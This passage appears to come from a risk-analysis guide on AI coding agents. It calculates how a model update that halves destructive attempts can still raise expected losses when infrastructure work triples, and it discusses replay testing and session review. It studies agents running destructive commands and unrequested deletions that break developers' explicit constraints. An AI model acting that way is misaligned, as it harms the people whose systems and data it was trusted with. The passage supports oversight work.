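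### After a model update

Suppose the company switches to a new model that halves the chance of an attempt in every kind of work. Because the model is more capable, staff triple the number of infrastructure sessions they give it, to 30,000 a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in code editing | 3 | 1.5 |
| Attempts in maintenance | 9 | 4.5 |
| Attempts in infrastructure | 20 | 30 |
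| All attempts | 32 | 36 |
| Dangerous attempts | 10.5 | 15.3 |
| Permanent losses per year | 1.05 | 1.5 |

Expected losses rise by 45%, even though the new model is half as likely to attempt something destructive in each kind of session. The new model would lower the total only if infrastructure work no more than doubled. Protection layers that let through 9% of dangerous attempts would have met the company's limit before the update, with 0.095 losses a year. After the update, they would allow 0.14 a year, or about one loss every seven years.

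Such a shift in the work is plausible. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent on operations rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. If operations sessions kept growing at that pace, they would triple in about 19 months.

The halving is also hard to verify before the switch. Even if the company replayed all 10,000 of last year's infrastructure sessions with both models and found 20 attempts with the old model and 10 with the new one, the new model's rate could be anywhere from 26% to 95% of the old model's. Expected losses after the update would then be between about 0.8 and 2.9 a year.

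A replay also needs a realistic copy of the systems the agent worked on. Williams and colleagues simulated these systems for coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a language model to imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one 12% of the time when the model had no extra information. This rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the model had the original transcript, the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

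But even a perfect replay covers only the jobs that people gave the old model. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts apply to the traffic they sampled and may not hold if a new model can do substantially different things. Two-thirds of the infrastructure sessions in the new estimate are extra work, some of which staff might not have trusted the old model to do.

The company should also measure destructive commands separately from other misbehaviour, because a model that halves complaints may not reduce unrequested deletions by as much. Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of misalignment fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints made up a growing share of what remained.

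The best check is therefore to review the new infrastructure sessions as they arrive. The first 3,000 would take about five weeks to accumulate and should contain three attempts if the rate has halved, or six if it has not changed. But a count of three or fewer would occur 15% of the time even at the old rate, so the company should keep its old attempt rates in the calculation until it has reviewed more sessions.
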